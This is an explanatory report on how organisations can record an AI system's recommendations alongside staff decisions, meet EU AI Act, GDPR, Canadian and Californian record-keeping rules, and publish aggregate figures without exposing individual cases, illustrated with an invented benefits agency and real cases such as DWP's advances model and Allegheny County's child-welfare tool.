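# Recording AI recommendations and human decisions, and reporting on them publicly without exposing individual cases

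## The case record and the public report

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers increasingly use AI systems to advise on decisions about people, but leave the decision to a member of staff. For example, software scores a benefit claim for fraud risk and an official decides whether to pay it, or software summarises a job interview and a manager decides whom to hire. Two documents can later show who did what and whether the arrangement worked. The first is a confidential record of each case, which links the system's advice to the staff member's decision. The second is a public report, which combines many cases and has no entry for any single one.

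Having a person make the final decision does not settle who is responsible. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it a myth that a human "in the loop" preserves accountability, because that person often reviews outputs already shaped by earlier choices about objectives and data. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a human decision as algorithmic even if it rests only partly on machine output, and they want organisations to keep records of the whole process, from buying the system to investigating complaints.

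### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a year. A model marks 1,000 of them "check" and 9,000 "pay". Forty caseworkers in four districts then decide what happens to each claim. Checking a claim delays payment until the caseworker has verified the claimant's evidence. The caseworkers mostly follow the model, but they pay 100 of the "check" claims without checking them and check 180 of the "pay" claims.

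| Model's label | Caseworker checks | Caseworker pays unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check" | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| "Pay" | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The label is the *recommendation*, which is whatever the AI system shows the person for one case. In other settings it may be a score, a ranking or a text. The *decision* is what the responsible person then orders, with legal or practical effect, which here means checking the claim or paying it at once. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. A count of overrides is nearly useless without their direction. Of the agency's 280 overrides, 100 were more lenient than the model's label and 180 were harsher. The agency's *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, is 97.2%. The *outcome* is whatever later shows whether the decision was right,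 such as the result of a completed check or an appeal.

Overrides are harder to recognise when the recommendation is a draft text. A caseworker might edit a drafted refusal letter just to tidy the wording, or might turn it into an approval, which changes the decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, attaches a flag to every edited draft to distinguish these two kinds of edit, which would otherwise leave identical entries.

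The *case record* is a stored entry linking one recommendation to the decision made on it and to what followed. A *system log* holds events that software records automatically, whether or not a person acted. An *audit trail* is all the case records and logs in time order, from which someone can reconstruct a past decision. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that the trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change leaves a trace, and should include the approvals under which the organisation put the system into use. The *public report* consists of published figures about many cases.

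Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a close real-world counterpart to the invented agency. It offers new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, an advance on their first payment. DWP's published transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine learning model that scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP also mixes in cases from a control group to guard against bias by the employee. The employee sees no score and does not learn that the model made the referral, so the employee's own notes cannot mention the model. Unless the department later joins those notes to the model's output, no single document will contain both the output and the employee's decision.

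### What a log leaves out

Suppose the agency's log holds four lines about one claim. The caseworker signed in at 9:02, the model returned "check" at 9:05, the caseworker opened the claim at 9:06, and she approved payment at 9:07. From these lines an auditor can tell that there was an override, when it happened, and from whose account, but not why. A payslip may have arrived that morning and cleared up the discrepancy the model had picked up. A manager may have told the district to clear its backlog by Friday. Or the screen may have shown the label in a corner where the caseworker never looked. The log would be the same in all three cases, even though the agency employs caseworkers to notice the payslip and would want to fix the backlog order and the badly placed label.

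In a parallel case from hiring, James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget, describes software that interviews candidates, condenses the transcript and scores the answers. An ordinary log will contain the hiring manager's approval, but not the parts of the candidate's answers that the summary left out or what the manager looked at before deciding. Miller proposes a "decision trail" that preserves the evidence available, the system's output, what the reviewer saw, and what they accepted, rejected or changed.

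Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, finds the gap in the same place. Organisations usually keep the inputs and the result, but less often record the step between them: which rule somebody applied, to which material and with what limits. Brandes states this as a general observation, but he also examined 25 of the statements of reasons that online platforms file in an EU database when they restrict content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it, with Brandes checking its grades, so the figure shows that the gap exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

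*Brain API* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision and counts how many the auditor could answer from the record alone. The auditor could answer two of the six on average from a plain log of one proposal and one verdict, and all six from the paper's own fuller decision record. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the record and the questions were designed by the same people. The questions that the plain log left unanswered are more informative. Two concerned the alternatives, one concerned which option the system had picked, and one concerned whether anybody could re-derive the decision. A "check" label followed by an approval is also one proposal and one verdict, so it would leave an auditor of the benefits agency with much the same gaps.

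The agency cannot fix this by asking for explanations later. Each caseworker handles about 250 claims a year, so her account of one claim twelve months later would be largely guesswork, even if honest. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) finds that medicine, AI regulation and content moderation all require an explanation to be a record of the reasoning as it occurred. Brandes adds that a record written afterwards may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

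### Three readers

Brandes, like Cobbe and colleagues, builds on a definition of accountability by the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. The definition is useful because it allows for forums with different needs. The information a court needs to assign liability may not help a claimant, and vice versa.

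The person affected by a decision needs the record of her own case, including what the agency decided, on what grounds, whether a model played a part and how she can challenge the result. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, says in an interview with Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that people cannot exercise their rights if they do not know that an automated tool was involved. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan sent notices to tens of thousands of residents, accusing them of having wrongly taken unemployment benefits. More than 1,000 of them declared bankruptcy because they could not repay the amounts demanded, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), and in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over 3,000 wrongful accusations.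 People who received these notices needed the records of their own claims rather than the system's overall error rate.

An auditor or a court must be able to open any case, including those nobody has complained about. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns* also cites an April report by the department's inspector general on another programme, pensions, where 8,000 automated decisions or letters left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. Someone had to compare the files with the letters to find these omissions, which a total would not have revealed.

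Auditors also need facts that no caseworker would think to write down. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system where software drafts visit notes and a safety office notices a run of delayed follow-ups. The office wants to know which version of the software was running at each visit and how often clinicians accepted the draft almost unedited, but the information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that courts review an agency's action on a record of what the agency considered and why, while the "reasons" of an advanced AI model exist, if anywhere, in internal patterns that nobody can yet interpret. A case record can at least preserve what the model displayed and how the person assessed it.

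The public, including MPs, journalists and campaigners, needs to see patterns across cases. On 9 October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, race or disability. An agency with good case records could work out all three without naming anyone. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". DWP's own transparency record describes a model that refers requests to staff, so the department presumably does not count a review before payment as an investigation. Much of what the public can learn depends on such definitions.

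DWP has published part of the pattern in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which compares groups of claimants by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then refused them. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals, but staff were no more likely to refuse them once referred. The assessment describes no individual requests, but its comparison is specific enough that the department committed to retraining the model.

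It is harder to tell whether the arrangement worked. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts the model's direct savings at under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff rejected. But the fairness assessment counts every request staff refused as a correct referral, so a wrongly refused claimant would count as a success. Schofield also concedes that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. DWP sent the same MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, which the committee published on 3 September.

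Officials in Michigan offered weaker evidence for a newer tool, which reviews food-assistance payments before they go out. They told state senators that it had checked 17,500 cases in three months and found more than $150,000 of "potential" errors in about 1,500 of them. The American Civil Liberties Union asked what evidence they had that the tool works properly. The question is fair, because those figures measure only the tool's activity, and the public would need to know how many of the potential errors were real.

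### What may not be published

A case record makes a decision intelligible through details the agency may not publish, such as a payslip, the illness that explains a missed deadline or the caseworker's doubts about a landlord's letter. Removing the names gives only limited protection. The agency's 280 overrides a year average seven per caseworker. If the agency splits them by caseworker and direction, most entries in the table will be single digits, and a neighbour who knows which office handled a claim, and roughly when, might identify it. But if the agency publishes only the total, nobody outside can see whether one district accounts for most of the harsher overrides. Recording and disclosing everything is not a solution either. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate disclosure raises concerns about privacy and surveillance, and that too much information can hide the part that matters.

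People who want to keep "individual decisions" out of the public domain may mean any of three things. Often they mean the affected person's case. Outsiders could learn something about her, directly or by working it out from published figures, so the protection has to prevent this while leaving her own access intact. DWP applies this strictly. Someone who reports a suspected fraud receives an acknowledgement but never hears how the case ended because, as Schofield explains, the department generally sees no lawful basis for telling a third party.

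They may instead mean the official's conduct. A table of overrides by caseworker can expose an employee even if no reader could identify a single claimant. She may take the blame for a choice largely determined by the model's design or an instruction from above. Exposure can also damage the records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen accountability-oriented record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Managers and auditors still have to see who decided what, so officials are protected mainly by rules about who may look at their records and for what purpose.

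Or they may mean a secret operation, such as a fraud investigation or the workings of a fraud control. Deleting names does not protect these. If the agency announced that its model never flags claims below a certain amount, fraudsters would learn how much they could claim without being flagged, even though the announcement exposed no claimant or caseworker. Trendall reports that DWP gives this kind of reason for withholding 17 fields of its transparency record, under an exemption for the prevention and detection of crime. DWP likewise told IBTimes UK that some of the criteria must stay confidential for a newer model, now on trial, that picks Universal Credit claims for review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*).

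When an agency withholds material about a secret operation from the public, an oversight body usually questions the agency instead. For example, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, took up concerns that DWP's processing of advances discriminated against certain nationalities. It sought assurance from the department and, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action. Selman worries that no such body oversees the withheld fields. A person refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain and appeal, but the transparency standard has no such route, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

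An agency that does not distinguish the three meanings will tend to withhold too much. The invented agency could publish that its caseworkers paid 100 "check" claims without checking them. Doing so would not identify a claimant, name a caseworker or show a fraudster which claims the model lets through.

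## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and published

An organisation can comply with the main European rules on AI record-keeping without recording what its staff decided. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to log their own operation, but contains much less about the people who act on the output. Canadian and Californian rules deal more with the decision itself, and data protection law limits how long anyone may keep the records.

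### Logging under the EU AI Act

The Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. If the invented benefits agency were in an EU country, its model would almost certainly be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and a model that assesses claimants' circumstances does profile them.

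The duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work. Under the definitions in the amended Act, an agency that builds a model for its own use is both. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

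Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, or to the deployer's monitoring in daily use. For most systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as aai-institute's technical guide *Record-keeping* points out.

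The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Article 12(3) requires the logs of these systems to show when each use began and ended, which reference database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item supports Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must show who checked the match, but it need not show what each person concluded or why.

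No such minimum list applies to the benefits agency's model. A log with only the "check" line from the earlier four-line example, the model's version and the input data could arguably comply with Article 12. The other three lines record what the caseworker did, quite possibly in separate case-handling software, so the shorter log would not show that she had overridden the model.

A regulator could read Article 12 more broadly, to include overrides. They are often an early sign that a model is going wrong, so they are arguably "relevant" to identifying risks, and a deployer that ignores them can hardly monitor the system well. This reading is sensible, but the wording does not require it. Only for biometric systems did the legislators specify that logs must identify the people who verify results, which makes it harder to argue that the general rule also covers them.

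The rules on human oversight do not fill the gap, because they cover what the overseer is able to do and do not expressly require a record of whether she did it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by disregarding or reversing an output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. Deployers must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

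Professional advice goes further than the text of the law. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of the named reviewer and their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An agency that followed this advice would be much better placed in a dispute, but it would still need to record ordinary cases, where the system behaved normally and a caseworker disagreed with it.

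Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs "under their control". If the agency's model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may hold all the logs, and the agency will need a contract that lets it retrieve them.

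### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 comes closer to requiring a record of the human decision, though only indirectly. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the systems in Annex III, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person who believes that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An agency that kept only the model's label could not confidently describe either.

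Suppose a caseworker checks a claim and then refuses it. If the model had marked the claim "check", as it had for 900 of the 1,080 claims checked in a year, the claimant has a good case for an explanation. For the other 180, the model had recommended payment and the caseworker overrode it. The agency might argue that Article 86 does not apply to these claims because it did not act "on the basis of" the model's output. Whether or not that argument is right, the agency can make it honestly only if it stored the label and the decision together, so that it knows which group the claim belongs to.

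BEUC, a consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, "a caseworker reviewed your claim with the help of software" would be inadequate, because it gives the claimant nothing to dispute. A commentary published by AlgoSoc expresses more doubt about the right's practical value, since the right covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

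The older right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but an organisation cannot safely assume it is exempt because a person makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency's caseworkers follow 90% of "check" labels, so a claimant could argue that the label had really decided her case. To answer her, the agency would want records showing that a caseworker had actually reviewed it.

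The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their own personal data, whether or not a machine took part in the decision. The copy can include a caseworker's notes about the claimant, but not necessarily the caseworker's name. In another 2023 judgment, about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the same court held that a customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data. He could not demand their identities unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the court required the employees' interests to be weighed.

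Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The authority can then request it from the provider or deployer. But this power covers only documentation created or maintained under the Act. If the Act did not require a note of the caseworker's decision, the equality body may have to rely on another law to see it.

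### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU changed the dates in July 2026 by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Many guides still give the old start date of 2 August 2026, and IAPP's article was written for that deadline.

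Operators of a model already in use may have longer to comply. If a high-risk system entered service before the new start date, the Act will generally apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if the benefits agency introduced its model in 2026 and never changed its design significantly, it might not have to comply with the logging rules until almost four years from now.

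It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date that an Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave before the Omnibus. But the right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already in use could also block a claim. The Commission's timeline does not mention Article 86. It would be unwise for an agency to assume that claimants have no such right yet, or for a claimant to rely on Article 86 alone.

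One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. Standards matter here because Article 12 is so general, and an engineer needs something more specific to build to. Two are relevant:

- **ISO/IEC 24970**, an international standard on AI system logging, was at the final-draft stage in mid-2026. It adds common requirements for logging events and a shared model for organising the information, which should make logs from different suppliers easier to compare.
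- **prEN 18229-1**, a European draft, was at the enquiry stage in mid-2026, when national standards bodies comment and vote. It covers logging together with transparency and human oversight, so it is the more natural place to link the log to what the overseer did.

Neither draft is law, and a provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal. An agency buying a system now cannot assume that a future standard will require the supplier to log overrides, so it should write the fields it needs into the contract.

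### What has to be published

The AI Act requires much more reporting to regulators than to the public. A public authority must register its use of a high-risk system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Before first use, it must also assess the system's likely impact on fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Police forces that use biometric identification on recorded material must report on it to regulators each year. None of these duties requires the benefits agency to publish how often its caseworkers overrode the model or how often they were right.

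Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to this. It binds federal departments and covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or assessments related to those decisions, so it applies even when an official makes the final decision. Departments must publish an impact assessment, document the systems' decisions, give clients a meaningful explanation, and tell them how to challenge the result. A person must make the final decision when the assessed impact is at one of the two highest of four levels.

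The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets the programme's objectives, but it largely lets them choose the measures. Under such a rule, the benefits agency could publish its average waiting time, which the model may well have shortened, and omit the 280 overrides. New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, specifies which ratios must be published.

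California's rules apply mostly to private organisations and are stronger on keeping records than on publishing them. Since October 2025, its employment discrimination regulations have required employers to keep automated-decision system data, including inputs and outputs, for four years, along with applications, selection criteria and other personnel records. An employer that complies will therefore usually have records of both the recommendation and the resulting personnel action for the same period, although the regulations do not require anyone to record why a manager departed from a score.

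The state's privacy regulations address the person's role more directly. They give consumers rights to notice, access and, in some cases, an opt-out when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business claiming this exemption needs a way to prove all three, and a log of approvals would prove at most that someone clicked to approve.

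In September 2026 California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer accused of breaking the ban will want to show that a manager made the decision, so employers have a reason to record the manager's part even where no rule specifies what to record. They also have a reason to produce records that suggest a human review even when no real one took place.

### How long to keep a record

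An appeal can succeed only if the evidence still exists, which is a reason to keep records for a long time. But under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and under *storage limitation* it may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs it. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. Keeping records also creates a risk, because a leak would harm even claimants who never had a dispute with the agency.

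The GDPR reduces the conflict between the two aims by making exceptions for legal disputes. A claimant cannot insist on erasure while the agency needs the data to establish or defend a legal claim. If only the claimant still needs the data for such a claim, she can ask the agency to restrict their use instead of deleting them. The agency cannot keep everything for ever in case somebody sues. It needs a retention period it can justify, which it can base on the appeal deadlines.

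Suppose the agency takes up to two months to check a claim. A refused claimant has three months to ask for an internal review, or up to twelve if she has a good reason for being late, such as a stay in hospital. The agency has three months to answer the request, and she has two more months to appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal's notice can take another month to reach the agency. For a claim that the model labels on 1 January, the latest dates are as follows.

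| Step | Ordinary request | Late request |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels the claim | 1 January, year 1 | 1 January, year 1 |
| Agency refuses the claim after a check | 1 March, year 1 | 1 March, year 1 |
| Claimant asks for a review | 1 June, year 1 | 1 March, year 2 |
| Agency answers | 1 September, year 1 | 1 June, year 2 |
| Claimant appeals to the tribunal | 1 November, year 1 | 1 August, year 2 |
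| Notice reaches the agency | 1 December, year 1 | 1 September, year 2 |
| Time since the label | 11 months | 20 months |

An agency that deleted its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, would lose them on 1 July, while it was still considering an ordinary request for review. Nobody could then show the tribunal how the model had labelled the claim. The agency should therefore keep its logs for 20 months from the date of the label, and its contract should require the supplier to do the same for any logs on the supplier's servers. If an appeal arrives, the agency suspends deletion of the logs for that claim until the case has finally ended.

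At 10,000 claims a year, keeping records for 20 months means holding about 16,700 at any time, compared with 5,000 under the six-month minimum. The agency can reduce the intrusion by keeping less about the claims nobody is likely to appeal. For the 8,920 claims a year that its caseworkers pay without a check, it could delete the payslips and medical letters early and keep a short entry with the label, the decision, the time, the caseworker and the model's version. It should keep these entries because a claimant who alleges that caseworkers single out people like her needs the unchecked claims for comparison. The agency would then hold full records for about 1,800 checked claims at a time.

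The 20 months follow from the assumed deadlines, and a real agency would also have to allow for any longer deadlines for other legal claims. If people had three years to sue for discrimination, for example, the agency could justify keeping the short entries for three years, but probably not every payslip. California likewise requires employment records to be kept for four years, which is longer than the three years workers have to complain to the state's civil rights agency. Canada's Privacy Regulations require federal institutions to keep personal information for at least two years after last using it for an administrative purpose, so that people have time to ask for it, unless the person agrees to earlier disposal.

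The agency may want data on ethnicity, health or religion to test whether its model or its caseworkers treat some groups more harshly, but the GDPR gives these data its strictest protection. The Omnibus extended to deployers a permission that was previously limited to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers may now process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Among other conditions, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The agency should therefore store these data separately from the case record, with their own deletion date and fewer people able to open them.

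## What the record of one case should contain

The law lets the organisation that keeps a case record decide most of what goes in it. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reviewed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the other systems involved and the human override in a single entry. He proposes his own format, but an agency does not have to adopt his or anyone else's. It can decide whether to include a field by asking what a claimant, an auditor or a court could not find out without it.

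### The fields in the order they arise

| Field | Question nobody could answer without it | Can anyone rebuild it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Case and person identifiers | Whose claim was this, and which entries belong to it? | Yes, from the claim file |
| Inputs and their source | What information did the model have, and where did it come from? | **No** |
| Model and threshold version | Would the same claim have had the same label a month earlier? | Yes, if the agency keeps a dated list of changes |
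| Recommendation as computed | What did the model itself produce? | Only if the same inputs always give the same result |
| Recommendation as displayed | What did the caseworker have in front of her? | **No** |
| Explanation and uncertainty shown | What grounds for trust or doubt did the screen give her? | **No** |
| Decider and authority | Who decided, and was she allowed to? | The authority, from staff records; the decider, **no** |
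| Decision | What did the agency order? | Usually, from the payment or the letter |
| Reason | Why did she follow or override the model? | **No** |
| Times | Did the evidence arrive before or after she decided? | **No** |
| Later changes | Who corrected the facts or the decision, and when? | Arises later; needs an entry on the day |
| Appeal | Did the claimant challenge the decision, and who won? | Arises later, in the appeal file |
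| Outcome | Was the decision right? | Arises later, if at all |

The software has to capture the items marked "no" at the moment of the decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a confident recommendation, what she had seen and whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem replied that both facts exist only at that moment and are lost unless something captures them then. This is opinion rather than research, but it fits ordinary case-handling software, which builds each screen from live data and keeps no copy.

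Inputs also disappear because newer data replaces them. Someone who looks up a claimant's earnings a year later will find the latest figure, which may not be the one the model used.

Names need to be kept in a separate file that fewer people can open. The record can carry a claim number and a code for the caseworker instead. An analyst can then count overrides without learning whose claims were involved. The records are still personal data, because the agency can join the two files.

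The threshold is the score at which the label changes from "pay" to "check". The agency can move it without changing the model, so the model's version number alone does not explain a label. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for choosing which tasks in a company to automate, requires an approver to sign every threshold change and links each result to the version in force.

The agency should register every claim as a human decision, so that each record has to name the person who decided it. Solozobov's format makes the name mandatory only when a person overrides the system or counts as the main decision-maker. If the agency registered its claims as model decisions that a person may override, the records of the 9,720 cases a year in which the person agrees with the system could have no name on them.

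### One complete record

A complete record of the claim from the earlier four-line log, which the caseworker paid despite a "check" label, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Claim 04417; a separate file holds the claimant's name, address and date of birth |
| Inputs and source | Earnings of £612 a month (claim form, 27 February); earnings of £1,212 (employer's report to the tax authority, 1 March); 14 other values in the stored input file |
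| Model and threshold | Model 3.2; "check" at 0.70 or above, in force since 12 January |
| Recommendation as computed | Score 0.74, "check" |
| Recommendation as displayed | "Check", in a red banner at the top of the page; no score |
| Explanation and uncertainty shown | "Earnings differ from employer's report"; nothing about uncertainty |
| Decider and authority | Caseworker C-17, District 2; may approve this payment without a supervisor |
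| Decision | Pay without a check (lenient override) |
| Reason | "Payslip received today shows £612. Employer's figure looks like a typing error." See document P-2 |
| Times, 3 March 2026 | Payslip arrived 8:41; model's label 9:05; caseworker opened claim and payslip 9:06; decision 9:07 |
| Later changes | 9 April: employer corrected its figure to £612 |
| Appeal | None |
| Outcome | Payment correct, as the employer's correction confirmed on 9 April |
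| Deletion date | 3 November 2027, 20 months after the label |

An auditor can now check the caseworker's reason. The record shows that the payslip reached the agency before she decided and that she opened it, and the auditor can look at document P-2 to see whether it shows £612. The auditor cannot rule out from the record that she would have paid anyway because her manager wanted the backlog cleared. The recorded times also don't show how carefully she read the payslip.

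The entries for 9 April must not overwrite earlier ones. If a clerk replaced the employer's £1,212 with £612 throughout, the record would show the model flagging a discrepancy that didn't exist and the caseworker explaining it away. Solozobov's format prevents this by sealing the record when the caseworker decides and putting anything that arrives later in a new entry linked to the old one.

For most claims that it pays unchecked, the agency will never learn whether the payment was correct. The outcome field for these claims should read "not known", because if it is left blank, someone will eventually count it as a correct payment.

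### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The record should contain both the recommendation the system computed and the one it displayed. The two are usually identical, but they differed in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

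The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores on some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with recalculated scores that the tool should have shown. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

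Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. When they were wrong, staff often acted as though they had noticed. Staff investigated 66% of all calls displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked as mandatory. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30% of the others.

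The investigations tended to support them. Among investigated calls in the same range of displayed scores, the county accepted families for services after more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The record should contain both the displayed score and the recalculated score. Suppose the tool displayed a score of 19 for a call when the correct score was 8, and a worker overrode the mistake by persuading her supervisor to close the call. A reviewer who saw only the displayed score would think she had ignored a serious warning, while one who saw only the recalculated score would think she had agreed with the tool.

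Nobody could have recreated the displayed scores afterwards either. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault, so they could not work out what the tool would have displayed for calls made before it was introduced. Some of the mismatches arose from changes in the facts of a case rather than from the fault. For example, a different person may be listed as the suspected perpetrator by the time the score is recalculated. This is another reason to store the inputs as the model received them.

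The study is good evidence for keeping both scores, but weaker evidence that people generally catch a model's errors. Even a correct score is only a prediction. The staff could also find the right data in the family records, and they had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Newer staff might have relied on the score more.

More recent field lists still tend to omit what the person saw on screen. Solozobov's list has a field for what the system would have decided, and *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) includes the model's recommendation among more than 25 fields, but neither has a field for the display. The benefits agency could add one without saving a picture of every screen. It could keep one copy of each page layout and store the layout's number and the displayed values with each case.

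### Records from outside the case

Even a complete record of one claim leaves some questions about that claim unanswered. If model 3.2 flags too many people with two part-time jobs, the cause may be the past claims its developers trained it on, or the definition of fraud the agency gave them. Cobbe and colleagues want records of the whole process, which they divide into four stages and twelve steps. They call a process with such records *reviewable*.

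| Stage | Steps | Example from the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why managers wanted to flag one claim in ten |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past claims the developers counted as fraud |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Instructions to caseworkers, and the case records |
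| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, and what the agency told claimants |

The case record covers little more than two of the twelve steps, use and consequences. The manager's order to clear the backlog belongs under deployment, so an auditor who suspects that it explains an override would have to look there. Cobbe and colleagues stress that organisations must record what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure. They also suspect that many such records are missing because nobody realised they would matter.

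The framework comes from English administrative law. A court that reviews a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether the court would have decided differently. For instance, an official must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check this without understanding the model's mathematics, from the factors the developers selected, the data the model received about the claimant, and the output the caseworker relied on.

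The version number in the case record, such as "model 3.2", should let an auditor find that version's test results, the name of whoever approved its release and any waivers. Ojewale and colleagues define a waiver as a recorded permission to depart from a standard control under stated conditions. If the agency had released model 3.2 before it finished testing on part-time workers, a part-time worker would want to know that for her appeal, but her own record would not mention it.

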